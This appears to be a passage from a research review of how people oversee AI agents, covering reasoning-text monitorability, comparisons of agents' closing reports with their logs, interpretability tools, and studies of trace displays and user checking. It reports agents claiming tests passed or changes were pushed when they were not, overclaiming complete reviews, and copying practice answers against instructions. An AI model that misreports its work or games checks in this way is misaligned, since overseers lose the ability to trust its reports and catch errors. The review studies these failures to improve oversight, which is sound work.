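By that looser standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue required reasoning. Another model tried to detect clue use from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used the clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. The detection rate was still about 99% for clues that needed no reasoning.

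The result is strong evidence that incomplete text can be useful, but the difficulty of the mathematics problems made it easier to detect that a model had used a clue. When a model reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without solving it, the missing solution is a warning. A payment decision needs no long derivation, so the lack of one wouldn't look strange. The invoice agent could notice a new account number and copy it in one pass, and METR's argument for faithful reasoning is weakest in cases like this. If the agent had to reconcile forty part-payments in three currencies, its working would probably reveal much more. METR also used a special prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them.

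This argument has led researchers to measure monitorability, the degree to which someone reading the reasoning can detect the behaviour of interest. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measures two components of it. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how completely the reasoning includes what a person would need to reach the same output. The researchers had a language model score both, and several frontier models scored high on difficult benchmarks.

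High coverage doesn't prove that the text gives the real reason. The invoice agent's plausible explanation, "the amounts matched, so I paid", could score well even if it were false. Emmons and colleagues propose using their scores to track how training and design choices affect a model, and to complement tests on models that try to evade monitoring.

The models METR tested date from 2025, and newer evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes the idea that reasoning text must be useful for monitoring whenever a task requires reasoning. METR's test is also worth repeating on each new model because a stronger model may be able to do in one pass a task that used to require written reasoning, and the old detection rate would then no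 longer apply.

### Closing reports compared with logs

Users usually read the agent's closing report, and the trace provides an independent check on it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and reports from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9% of the sessions used Claude Code.

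The researchers reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as READ, WRITE and EXECUTE. They then compared sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of steps that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. With P for the plan, L for the log and R for the report, and |P| for the number of steps in P, the two main measures are

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

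repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

Suppose an agent plans to read the settings, edit the code and run the tests. It actually reads the settings, edits the code and reads another file. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Its report, "I updated the code and ran the tests," is coded as WRITE, EXECUTE. Both steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive repair value means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

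| Measure | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logged actions that the report does not refer to | 5,115 | 90.6% on average |
| Planned steps that the agent abandoned | 2,646 | 27.7% on average |
| Divergence between plan and log | 2,646 | 0.357 on average |
| Reports closer to the plan than to the log | 2,327 | 38.7% |

The 90.6% figure reflects how short the reports are and is not a rate of dishonesty or error. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Even a perfect four-claim report could therefore have covered only 7% of the log.

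Departing from the plan doesn't seem to have caused problems either. Developers were no more likely to later change or remove an agent's code when the agent had departed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35).

When agents followed their plans, their reports resembled the log. The further they departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation could come from how divergence and repair are calculated. Both measures use the log, so a log with little variety will match the plan and the report poorly, which raises both scores. Adjusting for the length of all three sequences barely changed the relationship, but it didn't account for variety. The finding gives developers good reason to check the log after an agent changes its plan, though it doesn't establish that agents alter their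 reports to fit what they had intended.

None of these measures gives the share of false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure it by having a language model check claims against the log, and then coded 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model labeled 67% of those claims as supported, while the human coding supported only 36%. Agreement was so poor that the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. They deliberately chose a sample with a mix of verdicts, so 36% isn't an estimate for all claims. In one unsupported claim, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had run none. In another, an agent said it had pushed changes to a remote server, but the log contained no such command.

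Other studies set a task in advance, which makes false claims easier to identify. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Such an omission matters much more here than in the coding sessions, because the user had asked the agent to read every file. The runs with exaggerated claims were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

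*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, counts a report as unsupported only if the records contradict it. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, so the difference is only suggestive, but it supports spending limited checking time on claims of success. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both test cases, although it had never run that version.

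*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe what an agent observed or produced even when the task succeeds. Checking only the outcome would miss these errors. To check a claim such as "all tests pass", a reviewer needs to find the test command in the trace, confirm that it ran after the last edit, and read its result.

### Looking inside the model

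If neither the reasoning text nor the self-report mentions a cause, the model's internal activity may still contain evidence of it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic study the part of this activity that a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a pattern of activity affects later output, averaged over many contexts, and uses those effects to identify concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to write them (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, blog post, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, that these reportable representations lie in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

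An investigator who applied a tool like this to the invoice agent's decision might detect the concept of a changed account when the reasoning text mentions only the amounts. That would be a useful lead, but it wouldn't show that the concept caused the payment, because an effect averaged over many contexts need not occur in this one. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that most of a model's processing stays outside the reportable part, so a concept could influence the decision without being detected.

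Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system agent often failed to act on information that was available to it. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B made 112 attempts on locked log files. In 106 of them, the last explicit information in the history was that the file was locked, with no change since. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly about files whose state hadn't changed, its answers were almost perfect.

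To investigate further, the researchers used activation patching. They took two histories that differed only in whether a file was locked, ran the model on the unlocked version, and replaced part of its internal activity with the activity from the locked version. The effect on an output x is

R = (x_patched − x_unlocked) / (x_locked − x_unlocked),

where 0 means that the replacement had no effect and 1 means that it reproduced the whole difference between the two versions. For the command to move the file, replacing activity over the earlier history gave an R of up to 0.57 in Qwen3-8B. For the answer to "Is the file locked?", activity at the words of the question had most of the effect in the middle layers. Information may already have travelled from the history to the question by those layers, so the result doesn't prove that the answer and the action used different facts. It does show that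 an experimenter can alter one without altering the other to the same degree.

The same caution applies to asking an agent about its motives. If the company asks the invoice agent whether it knew that the accounts differed, a correct "yes" shows only that the model can work out the answer now, from the history and the new question, not that this knowledge affected the payment.

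## Studies of developers reading traces

The developer of the invoice agent can settle many questions about the failed payment by reading the agent's trace. The developer may need to look up which account received the money, reconstruct whether the agent checked the order before it paid, diagnose why it paid the account ending in 310, or decide whether to change the instructions or the payment tool. Researchers have tested trace displays on all of these tasks, but the evidence is much better for looking up facts than for choosing repairs. Interviews and surveys also suggest that few developers read whole traces in their daily work.

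### Looking up facts: AgentGUI

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits an agent's run into an activity feed, a timeline, a list of files and a console. Eight people used this interface and Hermes Dashboard, the viewer that comes with the agent in the study, to answer questions about what the agent did, where its time went, what files it produced, what it ran in the terminal and what went wrong. They got 93% right with AgentGUI, taking an average of 90 seconds per question, and 80% right with the dashboard, taking an average of 145 seconds.

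The study used a crossover design, in which every participant used both AgentGUI and the dashboard, so each person's speed with one could be compared with their speed with the other. If four people had used only AgentGUI and four others only the dashboard, one unusually fast reader could have produced much of the difference in speed. Participants read a different run in each interface, so no one could answer from memory. In one run the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it improved a prompt for medical questions. Half the participants started with AgentGUI and half with the dashboard, to balance the effect of practice.

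For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference between the two average times. If the interface didn't matter, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the eight differences would have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of these patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. It was 0.023 for time (6 patterns) and 0.031 for accuracy (8 patterns). For questions about where the agent's time went, it was 2/256, or about 0.008, which is the lowest possible value with eight people. All eight must therefore have answered those questions faster with AgentGUI.

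AgentGUI made this group of eight people faster on these runs, but the group is too small to give a reliable estimate of how much time it saves, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as rather homogeneous. The accuracy result is less certain than the time result because one person scored only 50% with the dashboard. Without that session, the dashboard's average would be about 84%.

The quiz told participants where to find the relevant information, whereas a developer investigating a real failure first has to work out where to look. In one of the runs, the agent had copied answers to its practice questions into the final prompt, against its instructions, and its score fell from 1.00 in practice to 0.42 on the test. This is a more serious problem than most look-up questions would cover, and an average over 14 or 15 questions per run doesn't show who noticed the cheating.

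### Following a run and finding the cause

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested their tool VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram, with failed actions in red and larger nodes for actions that took longer. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions. They used VibeTrace's diagram for five questions and the ordinary text log of OpenCode, the agent VibeTrace extends, for the other five. Each question was about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it.

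Participants answered 95% of questions correctly with the diagrams and 76% with the logs. They averaged 44.0 seconds per question with the diagrams and 99.7 seconds with the logs. But the multiple-choice questions listed the right cause among the answers, and participants read excerpts, so they didn't have to search the whole run. The averages also combine all three types of question, so the diagrams may have helped people follow the steps more than they helped them explain errors.

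*AgentStepper* (2026) describes a test closer to a developer's work, in which people had to find a bug in the program that runs an agent. The paper's debugger shows how the agent's code changed between steps and summarizes each event in a sentence. Six of 10 people with the debugger found the bug, compared with 2 of 12 in the control group. The gap is large, but an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07 if each result came from a different person. People who knew language-model agents well generally scored higher, so differences in experience between the groups could also explain part of the gap.

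A smaller study found no such advantage. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave six people the logs of two failed runs, of 71 and 90 messages, by Magentic-One, the team of agents used in several of the benchmarks. Each person examined one run with the researchers' tool, AGDebugger, and the other with a version that lacked the overview diagram and the ability to go back and edit messages. They had 15 minutes per run to describe the errors and propose fixes.

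The descriptions were equally good with both versions. Six people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that a better display leads to a better diagnosis. With AGDebugger, participants read for about ten of their 15 minutes before trying an edit. Five of the six still preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages.

### What VibeTrace's expert users did, and what they liked

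Yan and colleagues also observed eight expert users of coding agents as they used VibeTrace to produce a report on which film genres earn the best returns and a web application that turns an image into a bead pattern. The experts didn't use another interface for comparison, so these sessions can't show whether VibeTrace made them faster or more accurate.

Cursor movements gave a rough record of what the participants did. Six of the eight spent most of their time in the panel with the diagram, and the other two spent more than half of theirs in the ordinary conversation panel. The experts typically started with the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part of the run, and then opened only the steps they needed.

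The experts rated VibeTrace very favourably, giving it 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and agreed that the diagram was its most helpful part. One expert praised the diagram for laying out the workflow and making steps quick to find, but was also one of the two who mostly used the conversation panel. The diagram could still have been helpful, since a glance at it may be all someone needs. But neither time spent on a panel nor praise for it measures whether the person understood the run.

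One expert used a diagram to locate the errors in a run from his own project, then found an explanation for the failure in the agent's closing summary. The diagram showed three errors in red. He saw that the agent had recovered from one, a limit on web searches, and read the other two before turning to the summary, which attributed the failure to a missing file-writing tool.

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), 18 of 20 participants, about half of them technical, volunteered that flow diagrams were "extremely helpful" or "essential" for understanding complex failures. People are more likely to use a tool regularly if they like it, but its makers still need to test whether those people reach the right diagnosis.

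### Editing a message and running the agents again

AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message. A developer can edit an old message, and the software restores the agents to that point and lets them continue on a new branch. This makes it easy to test a suspected cause, though the restoration is only approximate. For a web-browsing agent, AGDebugger restores the page address and scroll position but not everything the website was doing. It also can't undo a sent email or, in the invoice agent's case, a payment.

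In the second part of their study, Epperson and colleagues asked eight new people to steer one of the failed runs to the right answer. They had 30 minutes and a list of the errors the first group had found. They made 24 edits, of which 14 added more specific instructions, five simplified the instructions and five changed the plan.

Only two of the eight got the agents to the right answer. One told the agents to sort a table of baseball statistics before reading from it, and the other had them use code instead of searching the web. Both had edited messages near the start of the run. Without a control group, the study can't show whether restarting with a better instruction would have worked just as well.

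Participants nevertheless rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5 on average. They said it helped them understand the agents, which could be true even if they failed to repair the run. But they often couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference, so Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times.

A developer also needs a repair that will work on the next run, which usually means changing the agent's standing instructions, tools or code. Changing one message fixes at most one branch of one run. AGDebugger lets users change an agent's instructions and model, but none of the eight participants did so. They seemed worried about breaking agents whose design they didn't know well.

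VibeTrace turns corrections into written instructions to help them carry over to later tasks. On a benchmark, this raised the share of programming problems solved from 65% to 68%. However, software simulated the user's feedback, so the result doesn't show whether people can identify useful corrections from a trace.

| What the reader has to do | Tool and participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
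| Mostly look up facts | AgentGUI, 8 | Hermes Dashboard | 93% correct, against 80% |
| Follow steps, locate errors or identify causes | VibeTrace, 20 | OpenCode's text log | 95% correct, against 76% |
| Find a bug in an agent's program | AgentStepper, 22 | Control group | 6 of 10 found it, against 2 of 12 |
| Describe errors and propose fixes | AGDebugger, 6 | Reduced version of the tool | Error descriptions equally good |
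| Steer a failed run to the right answer | AGDebugger, 8 | None | 2 of 8 succeeded |

None of these studies tested whether developers who used a trace display chose fixes that prevented later failures. Developers can make a fix last by writing an automated test that would catch the same failure if it recurred. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that developers rarely write such tests from what they find in traces, partly because monitoring products are separate from ordinary testing software.

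### How developers review agents at work

Participants in these experiments were given a trace and time to read it. To find out what happens in normal work, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked for the same large technology company. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite these interviews as evidence that developers rely on spot checks.

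The developers rarely monitored agents as they worked, and most never made a point of reading the reasoning text. Those who did look at it or the action log usually skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and produced results that were fairly easy to check. The habit could be riskier with agents that work for hours.

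Most of the checking came after the run, and much of it was spot-checking. One developer looked through the names and inputs of new functions for any that seemed unnecessary, while another checked that the agent hadn't missed important files. Developers also used other shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
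- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library themselves.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents often abandon planned steps, so relying on plans as a shortcut looks especially weak. Passing tests are stronger evidence, but several developers pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests.

Full review is rare because it takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Developers took longer to understand code they hadn't written, and agents produced a lot of it. When developers asked for a correction, the agent might also change other parts of the code, so they had to review everything again. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted agents. Some people still read everything when the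 stakes are high. One interviewee approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

Some developers ask the agent for a shorter account of its work. One interviewee had it draw a data-flow diagram of large code changes, to check that the main components were present and properly connected. Such a diagram may look like VibeTrace's, but it is the agent's own account, whereas VibeTrace draws its diagrams from recorded actions. Written summaries also leave out a lot. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the agents' closing reports and asked it to list the types of action they implied, it recovered roughly a fifth of the action log.

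*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of a wider range of developers, analysed responses from 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. That suggests more monitoring than the interviews found, although watching output is not the same as reading a trace. Only 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

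These figures are based on what people say they do. The researchers recruited volunteers, mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other suspect responses. The percentages may therefore not hold for developers in general.

The survey also asked how often developers approved an agent's actions without close review. These actions included running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully therefore don't always check the agent's actions closely, and some actions, such as a payment to the wrong account, don't show up in the code.

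Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines of code that have changed, were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey can't establish that inspecting diffs made developers more careful, since those who were already cautious may be more likely to inspect them.

Many developers would rather check an agent's work at selected points than watch everything it does. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was that subtle bugs would pass review.

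Developers have also begun to delegate review to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they delegated review more than any other part of supervision. Some had agents check the work several times before looking at it themselves, because they believed people and agents catch different kinds of errors.

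## Studies of people without technical training checking an agent's work

The accounts clerk who works with the invoice agent accepts or rejects one payment at a time. A display helps if it leads the clerk to accept fewer wrong payments without rejecting many more right ones. Whether the clerk trusts the agent is a separate matter, because people can come to trust an agent more without catching more of its mistakes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do.

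The participants in the most detailed studies were graduate students, finance professionals and employees of a technology firm, and most of them already used AI tools. The results may therefore be too optimistic for people with less experience, such as the clerk.

### What people miss in a list of steps

Magentic-UI is a research agent from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its screen lists the planned steps, describes each action in a sentence, summarizes groups of actions and shows browser screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people can check the agent's work from such a display. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm and already familiar with agents.

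In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, the final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the appetizer task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

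The errors were small but changed the result. One participant believed the log when it showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of those participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

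Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the steps only when the answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. Most wanted to do something else while the agent worked and review the run afterwards, but then found the text long and repetitive.

Some results were also hard to judge as right or wrong. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six recipes and thought that was good enough, but a benchmark would have counted it as a failure.

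### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarized finished runs in three ways. A flowchart showed the main actions as linked boxes. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text that linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. The researchers wrote all three by hand to test the designs before building software to generate them.

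Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. With each design, the participants judged three finished runs, two of which had a wrong answer. They could reply that they had too little information, and the researchers accepted that reply as correct for some tasks.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
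| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy. For the invoice agent, it would show an order lookup followed by a payment, the same steps a careful clerk would take, but the error is in the contents of those steps. VibeTrace's diagrams made it easier to answer questions about what an agent had done, but a diagram may not help people judge the result.

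The comparison between designs is weak, because each design had its own tasks and the specification may have had easier ones. The specification also took over two minutes longer per run than the others. Participants' preferences don't show which design is best either, because on average they ranked Magentic-UI's full list of steps best for checking an answer but liked using it least.

### More confidence in the same number of mistakes

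The third study tested a new interface that added a specification to the full list of steps. Each requirement in it had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and participants could click on the evidence for a requirement to see the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the standard one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

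Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that both extra correct judgements were about answers that were right. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

| Measure | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
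| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values and corrects for small samples. For the time taken to catch an error, g was −0.65, with a 95% interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so people may not have saved any time. For confidence in wrongly accepted answers, g was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. That interval barely excludes zero, and the comparison uses 11 judgements per interface.

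With the standard interface, participants were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new interface they were about equally sure of both. If this effect on confidence is real, the new interface removed a useful warning of errors. A company that tells clerks to ask a colleague when in doubt would catch fewer errors if clerks stopped doubting the wrong answers they accepted.

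The ticks may explain part of the increase, because they look like independent checks but add no evidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick if the agent had recorded it as complete, even when it wasn't.

Participants also tended to check the parts of an answer where they could easily tell right from wrong, such as the arithmetic, while missing an error elsewhere. The clerk, for example, might see ticks beside "order number matches" and "amount matches", check both and find them true. This gives the clerk more reason to believe those two statements, but not to believe that the account is right. If the clerk treats each successful check as evidence about the payment as a whole, they will become more confident without becoming more accurate.

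The study may also have hidden one interface's benefit to accuracy, because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### Taking part while the agent works

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that people should take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, because by the end those decisions have merged into one result. Their agent, PISTA, works in Microsoft Excel and pauses when it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps.

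At each pause, PISTA displays the formula, the cells involved and a short explanation. The user can ask a question, correct the step or let the agent continue. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old one for comparison.

This design is useful in a spreadsheet, for example, where one formula may fill 500 cells. Checking the formula takes less work than checking 500 results, and correcting it early stops later formulas from building on the mistake. For an irreversible action such as the invoice payment, a later review can't prevent the loss.

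Sixteen people aged 21 to 31 tested PISTA. Twelve were graduate students and four worked in financial analytics. All had used Excel before, and three quarters used language models often or always. Each person did one five-part task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

Participants completed an average of 53% of the parts with PISTA and 50% with the stripped-down version, so taking part made little difference to the quality of the work. They averaged 2.12 detected issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it. That count includes issues the tool pointed out, and Sabouri and colleagues do not report the difference as statistically significant.

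There is better evidence that PISTA improved participants' understanding. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the steps, reasons, formulas, errors and specific cells they mentioned. The average count was 4.38 with PISTA and 2.94 without it (p = 0.015). These counts measure how detailed an explanation is, not whether it is correct. PISTA also displayed formulas and reasons, so participants had more material to repeat.

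Sabouri and colleagues conclude that users caught errors they would have missed in a later review, and that good oversight depends on users taking part as the agent works, not on better reviews afterward. The first claim rests on what participants said in interviews. Nobody reviewed a finished run with the same formulas and explanations, so the study can't separate the benefit of earlier review from the benefit of better information. A fairer test would give two groups the same information, one at every step and the other at the end.

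Participants' trust in PISTA rose more clearly than performance did. They consistently said they trusted it more because they could inspect each step. One added that this trust meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Less thorough checking is hard to justify when nearly half of the parts were still not completed correctly.

### Noticing a problem and correcting it

A supervisor may miss a problem, or notice it but fail to correct it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined both failures in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, with 48 participants who supervised agents on live websites. The researchers compared four strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

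Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on a plan. But once a problematic action became visible, those strategies did not improve participants' success in correcting it to the same degree. A simple formula shows why these effects need separate measurements. Let a be the share of runs in which the agent attempts a harmful action, n the share of those attempts that the user notices in time, and c the share of noticed attempts that the user corrects. The share of runs that end in harm is then

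a × (1 − n × c).

Suppose the agent attempts a wrong payment in 20% of runs, and the clerk notices half of these attempts and stops half of the ones noticed. Harm occurs in 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 15% of runs. If agreeing on a plan beforehand halves the attempts, harm falls to 7.5%, although the clerk is no better at noticing or stopping them. If a warning instead makes the clerk notice every attempt, harm falls only to 10%, because the clerk still stops half of them.

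A company that measures only the harm might wrongly conclude from the first result that its clerks have become better supervisors. They would be just as likely as before to miss a wrong payment when the agent departs from its plan, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found coding agents often do.

Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee correcting it, as the aquarium task and the AGDebugger study both showed.

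Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found that people's interventions depended on whether they could recognize that a risky moment needed their judgement. A clerk who sees a button marked "Approve payment of €4,820" has control over the payment but no reason to hesitate, unless the button also mentions the account mismatch. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and greater human involvement alone did not make oversight effective.

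*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports on people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms and defaults that favour the seller. Asked whether they had noticed such designs, participants answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising an agent and 59% of the time when working alone. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed an action because the screen changed too quickly. Some avoided a manipulation without identifying it, so a good outcome doesn't establish that the supervisor was paying attention to the right thing.

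Researchers also cannot rely on people to report their own lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday AI use, found that users could describe having reduced their oversight but might not notice themselves doing it at the time.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of users' own reports of failed delegation, recommends organizing the display around the user's "mandate", meaning their expectations about how the agent should do the task. A mandate for the invoice agent might be "pay only to accounts on file". The display could then compare each action with that rule, so the clerk wouldn't have to read through a long list of actions.

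### Turning a trace into a plain-language account

Software can make a similar comparison after a run and write up the result. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, designed a method for producing such accounts for end users. It works as follows:

1. Software converts the trace into a sequence of steps and labels each item as a request, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response.
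2. A language model splits the request into requirements that someone could check separately.
3. At each step, a language model looks for evidence that each requirement has been met. It also judges from the agent's next action whether the agent treats the requirement as settled. Every positive finding must cite a place in the trace.
4. Fixed rules reject invalid citations and compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence.
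5. A language model turns the resulting report into an explanation of each step and a short summary, using only what the report contains.

The comparison in step 4 uses three yes-or-no values for each requirement: whether the agent acts as if the requirement is settled, whether there is evidence in the agent's own text, such as its reflections or tool inputs, and whether there is evidence from outside, such as a tool's output. The eight combinations have fixed labels.

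| Agent acts as if settled | Evidence in the agent's own text | Evidence from outside | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded (mismatch) |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence (mismatch) |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence (mismatch) |
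| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition (mismatch) |

Suppose one requirement for the invoice agent is "The account on the invoice matches the account on file." The agent requests the payment as if this were settled, but neither its reasoning text nor the purchase order supports it. The label is "ungrounded", and the summary could read, "The agent paid without evidence that the account was correct." This summary would be much more useful to the clerk than the agent's own closing message, but it would come after the payment.

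The method finds this mismatch only if the model writes a requirement about the account. The original instruction was to check the invoice against its purchase order, and a model might turn that into a requirement to check only the amount. The labels can also be too lenient. If the agent had written "the accounts match", the method could count that false statement as internal evidence and apply the label "self grounded", which it treats as agreement between behaviour and evidence.

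The only values for evidence are "present" and "absent", so a purchase order that contradicts the requirement gets the same value as one that doesn't mention it. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study wanted to see this difference, and the interface in the third study showed it with a cross or a question mark.

Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 runs by agents that answered questions. For 32 of the runs, human annotators wrote reference reports directly from the traces. The score for an automatic report is the share of the reference that it recovered:

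score = Σₜ (entries matched at step t) / Σₜ (entries in the human report at step t).

An entry covers one requirement at one step, and any discrepancy, including a wrong citation, counts as an error. The method's 32 reports averaged a score of 0.816. The researchers also gave the same language model the trace and asked it to fill in the whole report at once. The 31 reports produced this way averaged 0.061, and 74% scored zero.

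Despite the low score, human raters judged 27 of the 31 narratives that the researchers generated from these reports to be at least partly faithful to the trace. A wrong citation can make a report lose an entry without making the resulting story untrue. The larger problem was missing content. Raters considered 48% of these narratives sufficiently complete, compared with 94% of those from the full method.

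The method also scored lower on traces from TRAIL, averaging 0.644 over eight runs, compared with 0.904 and 0.842 on runs from the two agents the researchers built. The TRAIL traces contain mainly the agent's internal reasoning and no explicit calls to external tools. Having less information in the traces may have made the reports worse, but this comparison can't establish that, because it includes only eight TRAIL runs and they came from a different agent.

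A company would be more likely to ask a language model to summarize the trace directly, without first producing a structured report. Raters judged 12 of 26 such narratives (46%) unfaithful to the trace, but none of the 32 from the full method. They still considered 73% of the direct narratives sufficiently complete. Of the 23 direct narratives rated by both people and an automated judge, the automated judge gave 83% a positive overall rating, while the human raters did so for 22%.

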